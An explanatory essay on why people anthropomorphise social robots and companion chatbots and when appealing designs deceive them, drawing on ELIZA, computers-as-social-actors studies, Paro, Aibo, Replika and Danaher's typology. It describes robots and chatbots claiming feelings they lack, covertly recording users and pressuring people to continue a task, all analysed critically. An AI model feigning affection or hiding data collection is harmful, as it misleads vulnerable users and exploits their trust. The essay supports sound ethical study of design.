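# Designing Robots and Chatbots for Emotional Engagement and Honest Self-Representation

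## How people come to treat machines as companions

A social robot interacts with people through social signals such as gaze, speech and gesture. Nyholm's examples in *Social Robots and Society* (2023) include Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal that responds to touch, and the stylised humanoids NAO and Pepper. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a program that people talk to for friendship, romance or emotional support. Designers of both use faces, voices, memory and expressions of feeling to make people like the machine and come back to it.

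A care robot might say "I missed you" to a woman coming home after a week in hospital. The sentence is easy to program, and it helps the designer by creating goodwill at a moment when she might otherwise leave the machine switched off. If she feels welcome, she is more likely to talk to the robot and perhaps to follow its reminders about pills. She gets a greeting in a flat where nobody else was waiting, and her pleasure in it is real whatever produced it. But to miss someone is to notice that they are away and to mind, so the words suggest that the robot did both during that week. More likely, it stood on its charger and its software compared two dates. Whether the sentence deceives her is a separate question from why it affects her at all when she knows perfectly well that she owns a machine, and the second question comes first.

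### Cues, attributions and bonds

The words "I missed you" are a humanlike cue, a feature of the machine that, like a face or the pronoun "I", invites people to see it as human. The woman's interpretation of them is anthropomorphism, a person's attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Researchers often use one word for both. In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) argue for distinguishing them because the cue is part of the design, while the observer makes the attribution. They imagine a robot with eyes that backs off when somebody approaches. One onlooker concludes that it is frightened, another that it is politely making way, and an engineer may see only eyes that a colleague added for effect. Because people can interpret the same cue differently, finding out what they believe about a machine requires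 asking them.

People may not attribute human traits to a machine with a humanlike design, for instance because its cues are incomplete or clash, yet they may attribute such traits to a plain office computer. Phillips and de Visser offer Aibo, Sony's robot dog, as a case where people's response fits a non-human design, since they tend to treat it as a pet that needs training. But owners have mourned robot dogs, as Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) point out in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, so people can grieve for a machine without mistaking it for a human being.

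Engagement is how much an interaction absorbs a person and how long the person continues it. Researchers measure it through people's reports, behaviour or bodily signals. Attachment is a lasting emotional bond, shown by seeking the machine out and feeling distress at losing it. Engagement is easy to mistake for attachment, especially early on. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes a study in which people talked with a chatbot over three weeks and repeatedly rated the relationship. They began with enthusiasm, but their scores for intimacy and likability fell with each conversation. Conversely, a widower who switches on a robot only once a week but would be distraught if it broke has a strong attachment and very little engagement.

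A system represents itself honestly when its appearance, behaviour and words lead people to accurate beliefs about what it is and can do. Disclosure, an explicit statement that the system is a machine, is not enough. A care robot could open every conversation with "I am a robot" and still leave its owner believing that it had missed her.

### ELIZA and the polite students

People responded this way to machines long before the machines worked well. Between 1964 and 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in ordinary English. Weizenbaum (1966) explained the method in full in his paper *ELIZA*. The program scans the user's sentence for keywords. Each keyword has templates for splitting the sentence into parts, and each template has rules for reassembling parts into a reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", one template finds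 "you" and "me" and picks out the word between them, "hate". A rule then inserts that word into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The procedure is the same whatever the word means. When the program finds no keyword, it prints a general remark such as "Please go on" or returns to something from earlier in the conversation.

Weizenbaum made ELIZA talk like a psychotherapist because a therapist can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Patients also credit the other party with background knowledge, insight and reasoning. Weizenbaum called all of this "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

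Some users of Weizenbaum's program ELIZA wanted to be alone with it, as the title of IEEE Spectrum's *Why people demanded privacy to confide in the world's first chatbot* reflects. According to *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016), what shocked Weizenbaum most was that people believed the program understood their problems, and he went on to write *Computer Power and Human Reason*, an attack on the field of artificial intelligence. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) complicates the usual story of an inventor surprised by his own invention. Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research into human–machine conversation, including how people interpret and misinterpret it, and his first paper, in 1962, had already discussed a game-playing program that kept up a "wonderful illusion of spontaneity". He therefore expected an illusion, and was presumably surprised by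 how strong it was. This evidence is anecdotal, and gives little idea of how many users believed what, or how firmly.

Controlled experiments followed in the 1990s, when Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and their colleagues at Stanford reported that people unthinkingly apply to computers the social rules they apply to one another. This finding is known as "computers are social actors". In the best-known experiment, from 1994, a desktop computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture, tested them with 12 questions, told each of them that eight answers were right, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer's performance, some on the same machine and others on an identical one in another room. Someone who asks "How did I do?" tends to get a kinder answer than a third party would, and the students were similarly kinder to the computer when answering on it.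 They gave it 5.6 on average, against 4.5 from those who answered in the other room. The experimenters had removed nearly everything that might suggest a person, so the computer had no face or voice and referred to itself as "this computer", never as "I".

*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises related experiments in which users applied gendered expectations to computers with gender cues and favoured a computer on their own "team", even when they denied that computers warranted social treatment. Because of that denial, Reeves and Nass distinguished their finding from anthropomorphism, which they considered a conscious belief that requires effort. They proposed instead that the human brain never evolved a habit of checking whether social behaviour comes from a living thing, because for nearly all of human history it did.

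How far the finding still holds is in dispute. Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants, compared with 20 in the original comparison, and both groups gave the computer 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, so they may stop responding this way to today's chatbots within a generation. That is possible, but other explanations fit the result about as well. The 1994 comparison had only ten people per group, so chance may explain part of the difference it found. Heyselaar also acknowledges that participants may have been polite on both machines because they assumed that computers share everything through the cloud. Consistent with this, both groups' scores matched those of the polite group in 1994, but comparing raw scores across two countries and three decades provides only weak evidence.

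*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) still expects people to respond socially to chatbots that run on large language models, because these are newer than desktop computers and give far richer social cues. The stronger claim, that people treat machines just as they treat people, looks wrong. In *One size fits all*, another 2026 study, participants did a task that measures whether people leave a choice open for someone else, and they did not show robots the same consideration that people show humans. A weaker claim probably holds, that people respond socially to some machines, to some degree, without having to believe that the machine has a mind. That is enough to cover the care robot.

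### Machines that need looking after

ELIZA drew people in by seeming to listen, while the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy that went on sale in 1996, did so by seeming to need them. Its small screen showed a baby alien that the owner had to feed and water, and that died if neglected. Children and adults looked after it devotedly even though they knew it was not sentient. The sociologist Sherry Turkle described such toys as pushing people's "Darwinian buttons", the evolved responses to anything that seems to ask for care.

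Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, plays archive recordings in which Turkle argues that the long-running debate about whether machines can really understand missed what was happening to the people. She says that even a tiny amount of machine intelligence leads people to attribute life and mind to something they can interact with, and that those who know the machine does not understand still "experience themselves as in a relationship". The robot's "I missed you" belongs more to the tradition of machines that seem to need people than to ELIZA's, since it implies that the robot needs the woman.

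Robots soon did the same with a body. At MIT in the late 1990s, Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robot head that moved its eyes, ears and lips in response to people, and Sony began selling Aibo in 1999. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how such machines affect their users. Nyholm describes one camp that regards anthropomorphism as a bias or a category mistake, and another, which includes many social roboticists, that regards it as a tool for improving interaction between people and robots. Phillips and de Visser cite a meta-analysis that gives the second camp some support. It found that anthropomorphism benefited human–robot interaction, though the size of the benefit varied a lot with the task and the design. They also doubt that anyone could eliminate anthropomorphism, since people do it by default.

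### Three causes of anthropomorphism

The default tendency to treat machines like people varies from person to person and from day to day. Some owners name their robot vacuum cleaner while others never think of it, and a driver who starts the car without a thought one morning may plead with it the next. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, traced this variation to three causes.

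One reason people treat machines as companions is known as elicited agent knowledge. People know more about human beings than about most other things, and whatever resembles a human brings that knowledge to mind. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes an experiment in a driving simulator. Some participants drove themselves, some rode in a car that drove in silence, and some rode in a car that introduced itself in a soothing female voice as Iris. The voice, name and gender were enough to make the Iris group rate the car as more intelligent and trustworthy than the other groups did, and startle less when the researchers staged an accident.

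Another cause is effectance motivation, the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. In Epley's example, a driver has no need to explain a car that works, but when it won't start, the driver treats it as if it had a mind and gets angry with it. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested this cause directly in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. Across five studies, they either made a nonhuman thing seem less predictable or gave people a stronger incentive to predict it well, and both changes increased anthropomorphism. In a final study, people who anthropomorphised a thing then found it easier to understand and predict, which suggests that the habit helps, at least subjectively.

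The remaining cause is sociality motivation, the need for connection with others. Epley and colleagues showed people gadgets such as Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that runs away so that its owner has to get up and catch it. People who scored as lonelier on a questionnaire more readily attributed human traits to the gadgets. Because some other trait might explain this correlation, the researchers also induced loneliness, using film clips and other methods. People made to feel temporarily lonely were more likely to describe animals as considerate and sympathetic.

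Designers control these causes to different degrees. They choose the machine's voice and name, and they partly control how predictable it is. Users bring the third cause, loneliness, with them. But a company chooses its customers, and if it sells to lonely people, that cause is present before designers add any features. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, from November 2026, applies the theory to such a market and examines how older people's loneliness relates to their intention to buy.

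### Companion chatbots

Today's companion chatbots run on large language models, and their fluent language may be the most powerful cue of all. Reinecke's *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* cites studies in which infants who cannot yet speak take communication as a sign of an agent, often more readily than physical resemblance. Adults seem to respond similarly. In another study it cites, 67% of participants attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, though that degree may be very small and a survey answer does not establish a settled conviction. People with technical knowledge can also come to see a chatbot as conscious. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included testing the language model LaMDA for discriminatory speech, became convinced through talking with it that it was sentient, which Google denied.

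Karpas names PolyBuzz, Character.AI, Talkie, Chai and Replika as five of the most popular companion apps. Julian De Freitas, who studies such apps at Harvard Business School, told Karpas that his team had earlier found that they made people feel less lonely.

Present-day chatbots also differ from the older machines in ways that the older experiments could not capture. *The User-In-Context Framework* notes that the Stanford studies typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas a present-day chatbot adapts to its user and keeps a record of past conversations. Babel and colleagues see a further change, which is that the machine itself can now claim to have a mind. ELIZA's users had to read understanding into the program themselves. A companion chatbot can claim intentions and feelings in the first person, and sometimes a lasting self that carries them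 from one conversation to the next, which Babel and colleagues call a claim to selfhood. The care robot's three-word greeting makes that claim by implying that someone was there all week and felt her absence.

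## Judging whether an appealing design is deceptive

A designer who wants to keep "I missed you" in the care robot's script has to decide whether the greeting deceives the woman who hears it. Philosophers and roboticists would disagree, partly because they mean different things by deception.

### Two definitions and a robot seal

The makers of Paro, a robot seal, designed it to remind people of a pet and relieve some of their stress, and nobody involved claims that it is alive. The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper do not consider this deceptive. They define deception as creating false beliefs on purpose. In their view, a robot's design deceives only when it misleads people into taking the machine for a real human or animal, and Paro can comfort people who do not make that mistake.

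Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who study the ethics of robotics, define deception as causing someone to hold a false belief, whether or not anyone intended it. Birds avoid the viceroy butterfly because its markings resemble those of the inedible monarch, though the butterfly doesn't intend to fool them. Toymakers don't mean to fool adults either, yet some people with dementia who are given ordinary baby dolls as therapy believe the dolls are real babies and try to feed them. By this definition, Paro deceives anyone who comes to believe, because of how it looks and moves, that it has feelings or cares about them. *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023), a report by the American consumer group Public Citizen, applies a similar test to software, counting a system as deceptive if it can systematically induce false beliefs in users, even if it has no goals of its own.

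The two definitions differ over whether deception requires intention and over which false beliefs count. A woman may know that Paro is a machine and still believe that it enjoys being stroked. The Sharkeys would count her mistake, but Sorell and Draper would not, because she hasn't confused the machine with an animal. The two disputes are separate, so someone could require intention and still count beliefs about feelings. On that view, a company that made Paro coo to convince people that it was happy would be deceiving them.

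If deception requires intention, a company can avoid the charge by never asking what its customers believe, but counting any false belief as deception would make an honest product deceptive whenever one customer was confused. Public Citizen's word "systematically" rules out the case of the single confused customer. Testing largely solves the other problem, because a team that finds many of its testers believing that the robot pined for them, and ships the greeting unchanged, can no longer claim the belief was unintended.

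Official guidance hasn't settled when an appealing design is deceptive. Under the fourth principle of robotics from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and their machine nature should be transparent. "To exploit" could mean that the designer intends to exploit users or only that the design has that effect. A robot can also be transparently a machine and still persuade its owner that it loves her.

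### Danaher's three kinds of deception

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher says a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people attach to that signal, usually by being false or misleading, and this serves an ulterior end. The signal can be a sentence, a gesture or a face. The end can belong to the manufacturer, so the definition doesn't require the robot to have a mind. Danaher adapts the definition from Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who point out that expectations vary with the conversation. If a friend asks what you thought of their poem and you answer "you must have put a lot of work into it", you are dodging the question in a way that is acceptable between friends.

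Danaher then sorts deceptive signals by what they are about:

- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the robot. A medical robot might exaggerate a patient's illness in order to sell treatment. Danaher thinks that the ordinary rules for human liars cover such cases.
- **Superficial state deception** consists in signalling an inner state or capacity that the robot lacks. The greeting "I missed you" is a candidate.
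- **Hidden state deception** consists in concealing a capacity or state that the robot has. In an example from Margot Kaminski and colleagues, a robot appears to look away from its user, as a tactful person would, while a concealed camera goes on recording.

Other writers often group superficial and hidden state deception as dishonest anthropomorphism, the use of humanlike cues to exploit people's tendency to treat machines as human. Danaher objects that either can occur without the other. For example, a robot with painted eyes falsely suggests that it can see, but it conceals nothing.

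More controversially, Danaher argues that superficial state deception is usually not deception at all. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so a woman has to judge whether her partner loves her by what the partner says and does. He argues that no other evidence, such as a biological body or a normal brain, could outweigh behaviour. Some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue, and nobody who learns this decides that their affection was fake. He concludes that behaviour is the best evidence of feeling, at least for deciding how to treat others. So if a robot behaves consistently and completely as though it cares, people are entitled to believe that it does, and it doesn't deceive them by saying so. Danaher calls this view ethical behaviourism. It is a claim about evidence, and it leaves open what feelings are and whether robots have them.

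Danaher's argument is weak in its treatment of rival evidence, which covers bodies and brains but not the designer's knowledge of why the robot said what it said. A partner's behaviour is good evidence of longing partly because little else would explain it. A comparison of two dates fully explains the care robot's greeting, and somebody chose the words because they sound like longing. The argument is stronger for a machine whose behaviour has no such simple explanation. A chatbot built on a large language model may be one, although its training on human writing could also explain why its words sound heartfelt.

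The greeting is doubtful even on Danaher's terms. He accepts that painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, and would check whether its gaze follows people around the room and whether it can describe their clothes. A person who missed the woman might have rung the hospital or asked the neighbours, but the robot did nothing like that. Danaher would call its affection incomplete rather than false, which seems generous when it showed that affection only in one sentence.

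Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whom Danaher discusses, defend emotional cues without claiming that the robot feels anything. They argue that a smile or a whimper triggers an emotional reaction directly, which helps the two parties coordinate, and that this "does not require any false beliefs". Their account fits the students who were polite to a computer while denying that it deserved politeness. It also fits a restaurant robot that hesitates before taking a plate, since the hesitation gives the diner time to react whether or not the robot feels unsure. But a cue that works without a false belief may still produce one, and a sentence about last week is more likely to do so than a pause.

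### Why hidden recording counts as betrayal

Danaher objects much more strongly to concealment. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Avishai Margalit between thin relations, such as a sale under a contract, and thick relations, such as family and friendship. A shared history and a sense of belonging hold thick relations together, and the people in them owe each other loyalty. Betrayal gives the person betrayed good reason to reconsider what the relation meant, and it typically involves a third party, as an affair does. Danaher argues that companies sell some robots as friends and carers, and that these robots build a shared history with their users. A companion that secretly gathers information for its manufacturer therefore betrays its user, and the company can't escape the duty of loyalty by pointing out that the friend is only a device.

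Danaher says that if every friendship with a robot is fake, it is hard to explain what is especially bad about a robot spying on its friend. I think it is especially bad because the user trusted the machine as she would trust a friend, and somebody used her trust against her. A con artist who feigns friendship to learn a widow's bank details wrongs her more than a stranger who steals her post, and the fake friendship makes the wrong worse. Danaher also mentions another way to provide the same protection, which is to impose the duties that lawyers owe to clients and trustees to beneficiaries.

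Danaher's "Cyrano" question is useful whichever approach a designer prefers. In Edmond Rostand's play, Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano wrote. A robot's user is in a similar position because somebody else wrote the robot's affectionate lines, and she needs to know whose motives they serve. "I missed you" may serve a health service that wants her to take her pills, or a company that wants her to renew a subscription.

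### Judging by effects

Sorell and Draper think that deception by robots is wrong only when the deceiver wants to benefit from manipulating people. The Sharkeys reply that good intentions don't prevent harm, so designers should judge a deception by its likely effects on individuals and society. On their view, whether a design deceives people is a separate question from whether it is acceptable. Paro may deceive some of its users and still be acceptable, because there is evidence that robot pets can improve vulnerable people's health and well-being. A robot at a trade show may give an informed audience the illusion of life without harming anyone.

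They expect two sorts of harm. First, people who believe that a robot cares about them may neglect human company, tell it private things, or buy what it recommends. Relatives may also visit an old person less often because they think the robot provides enough company. Second, people who overestimate a robot's understanding may put it in charge of things it can't handle. For example, a robot minding a child would have to distinguish between a child picking up scissors for a craft project and one about to poke them into a toaster.

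Much of this is conjecture, as the Sharkeys acknowledge. Nobody could ethically leave babies with robots as an experiment, so the Sharkeys draw on evidence from neglected children in Romanian orphanages and from Harry Harlow's monkeys, which grew up with dummy mothers made of wire or cloth. Those cases show what a severe lack of living company does, but not what a robot does to a child who also has parents and friends. The approach is also hard for designers to apply, because they have to predict a robot's effects before launch, perhaps over years of use. Still, some of the predictions are easy to check. For example, a company can find out whether families visit less once the robot arrives.

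### Simulated affection

Robert Sparrow's objection doesn't depend on such predictions. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, wrote when Sony was selling Aibo and researchers were proposing robot pets as company for lonely old people. The argument has these steps:

1. Robots feel and experience nothing, and will remain imitations for the foreseeable future.
2. The most important benefits of a pet depend on its being a creature with experiences, which can share a walk, need its owner and return affection.
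3. To get those benefits from a robot, an owner must therefore mistake it, consciously or unconsciously, for a real animal.
4. People have a duty to themselves, though a weak one, to see the world accurately, and an owner who indulges in this delusion violates it.
5. Designing and making robot pets is unethical in so far as it presupposes or encourages the delusion.

Sparrow grants that a robot might have some of a pet's other benefits. Stroking soft, warm fur might relax people even if there is a machine underneath, and a robot dog gives its owner something to talk about with visitors. So the argument doesn't rule out a robot pet that offers only these benefits. Nor does it rule out buying a robot for fun, which Sparrow suspected most of Aibo's roughly 90,000 buyers had done.

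The argument depends most on its third step, which is also the easiest to doubt, because an owner might enjoy the appearance of affection without believing in it. The fourth step is modest by Sparrow's own account, and it isn't obvious that a weak duty to himself should outweigh the comfort a lonely man gets from an illusion he prefers. But we can object to Sony's advertising, which Sparrow quotes, without any philosophy. It called Aibo "a true companion with real emotions and instincts" and insisted that it was not a toy. The robot actually had programmed states with names like "happiness" and "fear", which it displayed with its eyes and tail, so Sony misled any customer who believed the advertisement.

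Sherry Turkle objects that when a robot laughs, cries or expresses concern, people wrongly think the relationship is mutual. Danaher quotes her summary, "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". Nyholm reports a related claim by Aimee van Wynsberghe, that the relationship rests on deception because a robot can't truly reciprocate and only uses the appearance of reciprocity to gain acceptance. Monti (2026), in *Missing the human in AI*, argues that chatbots such as Replika risk dehumanising people by inviting emotional engagement where reciprocity is "structurally impossible".

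Part of this objection isn't about deception. Turkle observed that people who know a machine doesn't understand them can still feel that they are in a relationship with it. These people have no false belief for an honest designer to correct. If Turkle is right, they lack somebody who cares about them in return, and a candid robot would leave them just as badly off. A designer might reply that not all care has to be mutual, since patients don't demand that a nurse feel affection on every shift, only that the nurse treat them well. That is a fair defence of a robot that brings the pills in a friendly manner, but a weaker defence of one that says "I missed you", which a tactful nurse would probably not say unless it was at least partly true.

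Beatrice Marchegiani connects false beliefs with autonomy, a person's ability to run their own life. *Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (Marchegiani, 2024) discusses chatbots that people mistake for humans, and cites a 2023 study in which people told the two apart only 60% of the time. Someone who makes this mistake relies on a false belief when deciding what to confide and how much time to give. In a 2025 journal article, Marchegiani extended the claim to users who know they are talking to a chatbot, because its humanlike features can still lead them to false beliefs about it.

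A man who knows that his companion is software might still think it gets lonely and stay in on Friday out of kindness, even though it may not feel anything. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, found that autonomy was a central concern across 22 studies of humanlike chatbots. Some of these studies describe users who credit a chatbot with expertise and rely too heavily on its advice, and others users who disclose more because it seems to care.

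People often act on false beliefs without losing control of their lives, so Marchegiani's claim needs a limit. A natural limit is to apply it only to beliefs that bear on a choice that matters to the person. If the woman wrongly believes that her robot's eyes are its cameras, the mistake may not matter to her until she undresses in front of it. Believing that the robot missed her may affect whether she goes to stay with her sister.

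### The make-believe defence

All these objections depend on the assumption that people who respond warmly to a machine believe something false about it. Filmgoers cry over characters they know are invented, and we don't usually consider the film deceptive. In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Rodogno (2016) uses philosophical work on such emotions to challenge Sparrow's charge of sentimentality. If an owner's affection for a robot dog resembles a reader's affection for a character in a novel, it doesn't require delusion.

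Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, offer a detailed account of how this could work. They propose that people talk to a robot as if to someone, while knowing it is an artefact, because they treat it as a depiction of a character, much as they treat a puppet. Any depiction, they argue, involves three scenes. For Michelangelo's *David*, these are the piece of marble, the marble seen as a depiction of a man, and the scene the viewer imagines, in which David prepares to fight Goliath. For the care robot, they are the machine on a charger, the voice and face that do the depicting, and the imagined scene, in which a character has been at home all week and missed her. On this account, the company isn't lying, just as an actor isn't lying when he tells Juliet that he loves her.

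Clark and Fischer illustrate the idea with a conversation between three Danish adults and Smooth, a robot that spoke English and had no arms. When Smooth said "Cheers!", a woman they call Beth answered "Cheers", lifted her glass and laughed. Then she turned to a companion and spoke in Danish, which would have been very rude in front of a person. The depiction account explains how she could play along with the character one moment and ignore the machine the next. Other accounts might explain this too, since people also ignore dogs and small children while talking to each other, and they don't regard dogs or children as fictional.

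Malle and Zhao (2023) distinguish two claims made by Clark and Fischer: that robots are depictions, and that people conceive of them as depictions. A designer who defends a robot as make-believe needs the second claim to be true. A toddler who tries to feed fish to a toy seal isn't pretending, even though the toy is a depiction of a seal. Asking users whether they know they are pretending isn't enough to settle the matter. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, argues that people may be poor at noticing whether they are treating a robot as a depiction, so their reports may be incomplete or inaccurate. It would help to observe their behaviour too, since a woman might say that her robot has no feelings but still come home early so that it won't be alone.

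### When the user forgets the fiction or cannot leave it

Suppose that in her first month with the robot, the woman takes the greeting as theatre. A stage, an interval and a curtain remind an audience that they are watching a play, but the care robot has none of these. Clark and Fischer themselves class social robots among the depictions that are not displaced in space or time, so the character is in her real kitchen, talking about her real stay in hospital. After a year, she may have stopped pretending without deciding to. Ferrario and colleagues' review describes something similar with chatbots, where long role-play can stabilise the machine's role as friend or partner and create expectations of loyalty.

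The robot also mixes fiction with fact, including medical advice, which a novel's narrator seldom gives. When it tells her to take the white pill at eight, she has to believe it, but when it says in the same voice a moment later that it missed her, she has to treat the words as part of a story. The philosopher Tom Roberts regards AI companions as fictional characters with whom people make-believe. As Neuroscience News reports, he warns that such characters can follow the news and voice opinions about it, and may persuade users of falsehoods because they seem friendly.

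Make-believe also depends on being free to stop. A reader can close the book, but a resident whose care home relies on a robot for reminders can't easily give up the character and keep the reminders. With companion chatbots, attachment may make it hard to stop. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Replika stopped engaging in erotic conversation in 2023, users were so distressed that the company posted information about suicide prevention. It later restored the feature for users whose "relationship" had begun before the change. These users presumably knew that Replika was software. People also grieve over cancelled television series, so the users' distress doesn't prove that they had a false belief, but few viewers become so distressed that they need a helpline. The comparison with fiction is less reassuring when it is this hard to stop.

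So the defence works for some users and designs, and a company can lose it. Sony could hardly have told critics that Aibo was harmless make-believe while telling customers that its emotions were real. The defence also does not cover concealment. If the character looks away while the machine records, a real company still receives a recording of the real woman. Clark and Fischer's account allows for this, because it includes the "authorities" responsible for a robot (its designers, makers and owners) alongside the character and the audience.

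### What people call deceptive

The philosophers' disagreements don't show how ordinary people see these cases. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues (2024) tested Danaher's three kinds of deception on 498 people recruited online. Each participant read one of three short stories, assigned at random, then rated how much they approved of the robot's behaviour and how deceptive it was. They also explained how they would justify the behaviour and said whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive.

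| Kind of deception | What the robot did | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Gave a common justification | Named another deceiver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External | Told an elderly woman that her dead husband was alive | 22.7 | 62.4 | 58% | 21% |
| Superficial | Said that it was in pain while helping to move a heavy object in a shop | −39.3 | 60.4 | 27% | 25% |
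| Hidden | Recorded people without their knowledge while working as a housekeeper | −74.6 | 78.3 | 24% | 80% |

Participants agreed with Danaher that hidden state deception is the worst. Most who read about the secret recording also blamed somebody besides the robot, usually the owner or manager of the property. But participants disagreed with his view that superficial state deception is usually not deception. They rated the claim of pain about as deceptive as an outright lie. Yet they disapproved of the claim of pain and approved of the lie, which most justified as sparing the woman's feelings or preventing harm. This suggests that people, like the Sharkeys, separate whether something is deceptive from whether it is wrong.

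Rosero and colleagues acknowledge a serious flaw in the comparison, which is that each kind of deception appeared in only one story and the stories differed in other ways. The lie comforted a widow, while the claim of pain led a colleague to stop the robot and give its work to another employee. If the widow's robot had claimed to miss her husband too, and the shop robot had lied about a delivery to get out of work, the approval ratings might well have been reversed. The ratings therefore provide little evidence about superficial state deception in general, and no direct evidence about "I missed you". The evidence about secret recording is stronger, because the gap in ratings is so wide and because it fits the anger that real cases have caused.

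Rosero and colleagues also predicted that more people would be unsure whether the claim of pain was deceptive, because scholars disagree so much about it. They found no such difference. But people can be sure of their answers and still disagree with one another, and the deceptiveness ratings for the claim of pain varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

### Whether informed consent can cure the problem

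Customers may still be misled about a robot after a company has explained it and they have agreed to its terms. Rosero and colleagues describe an example involving iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner. During tests of new software, the robot captured images of people in their homes, including children and somebody on the toilet. Contractors labelled the images as training data, and some of the images ended up in social media groups. iRobot confirmed that the people had agreed to the collection of images in their user agreements, but it is hard to believe that they had pictured this.

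Berzuk and colleagues explain why a signature is not enough for informed consent, which in medicine and research requires people to understand what they are agreeing to. A patient who consents to a "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will take out a whole organ has not given informed consent. A robot's abilities are hard to grasp, and its body suggests the wrong ones. For example, a robot that shuts its eyes can still see through a camera elsewhere. Customers also usually have to accept the whole contract or go without the product. Somebody with dementia may be unable to consent at all.

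Berzuk and colleagues make the more radical claim that understanding may not be enough either. In one experiment they discuss, people did a dull task after being told they could quit at any time. When they tried to quit, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Some said they had gone along with it because they believed the robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected. They had correctly seen it as a rigid machine, and this made them more compliant. The experiment counts against the idea that knowing the facts protects a user, though it is about pressure more than deception, and people give in to pressure from other people as well.

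Berzuk and colleagues argue that social robots necessarily deceive because they present social understanding and feeling that they lack. This claim is too strong. A customer-service robot's smile signals that people can approach it, which is true. Their criticism of Danaher is more persuasive. They read him as ranking superficial state deception low because overestimating a robot merely makes people cautious. His stated reason is different, as the argument about behaviour shows, but their objection still holds because people who overestimate a robot may trust it too much.

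Consent seems to work best for a fiction that the user understands. When the woman sets up the robot, she could say that she knows it doesn't miss anyone but would like the greeting anyway. That would answer Sparrow's objection, since she would not be deluded, and largely answer Marchegiani's. It would not permit secret recording, because to consent to that she would need to know what the robot records, when, and who sees it. Her consent would also effectively lapse if she later came to believe the greeting, so somebody would have to check. Berzuk and colleagues advise designers to make the pretence as transparent as they can and to confine it to matters with little bearing on the user's decision. For the rest, they suggest a legal model based on bars. A bar that profits from selling drinks owes its customers some care, because it encourages the risk and alcohol makes them less cautious.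 A company that profits from a robot's charm could owe its users similar care.

### Questions for a designer

None of the definitions gives a designer a complete test, but between them the arguments pick out the facts worth establishing about a feature:

- **Does it conceal anything that the machine does?** If a gesture or phrase hides recording, or the passing on of what the user confides, it is deceptive however charming the character is.
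- **What do users come to believe because of it?** The people to test are those who will live with the machine, after months as well as on the first day, and by what they do as well as what they say.
- **Would they choose differently if they knew better?** A false belief matters most when it affects their money, their health, their secrets or the time they spend with other people.
- **Has the company offered the fiction as fiction?** Advertising that promises real emotions rules this out, and so does a machine that insists on its feelings when somebody sincerely asks.
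- **Can the user stop playing without losing something that she needs?** The woman should be able to turn off "I missed you" and keep the reminders about her pills.
- **Whose purpose does it serve, and would she mind if she knew?** A greeting that makes a homecoming pleasant may pass. The same greeting, timed to appear just before her subscription runs out, should not.

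## Choosing features that make people attached

People get used to a pill reminder that only beeps and start ignoring it, so designers add a face, fur or a fond greeting. Each addition draws on a response that people already have to babies, pets or friends. Some of these responses don't depend on a false belief about the machine, so a team that understands why a feature works can sometimes find a plainer one with the same effect.

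### Body, gaze and touch

In the 1940s the ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a large head, big eyes and round cheeks make adults want to look after a baby, and that puppies and dolls with the same proportions have a similar effect. Breazeal gave her robot head Kismet large eyes and a babyish face. People tend to speak slowly and with exaggerated intonation to anything that looks like an infant, which made their speech easier for Kismet's software to analyse. A babyish face also helps to represent a robot honestly, because people expect little knowledge or skill from something that looks like a baby.

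Paro is a robot shaped like a baby harp seal. As Indurkhya notes in *Ethical Aspects of Faking Emotions in Chatbots and Social Robots* (2023), it has antibacterial fur, moves its head and flippers a little, opens and closes its eyes, and purrs like a cat. Its design has hardly changed in about twenty years. A seal was a shrewd choice because most people have never held one, so they can't find the robot disappointing by comparison, as they might with a robot cat.

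Cory Kidd at MIT used a weight-loss coach called Autom to test what a body adds. Autom was a touch screen with a robotic head on top that followed the user with its eyes. Kidd asked 45 people to record what they ate every day for at least four weeks. A third of them used Autom, a third used the same touch screen without the head, and a third used paper. The Autom group kept going for an average of 50.6 days, the touch-screen group for 36.2 and the paper group for 26.7. The two computers did the same task, so the extra two weeks with Autom presumably came from the head. The experiment didn't test whether a babyish head works better than any other.

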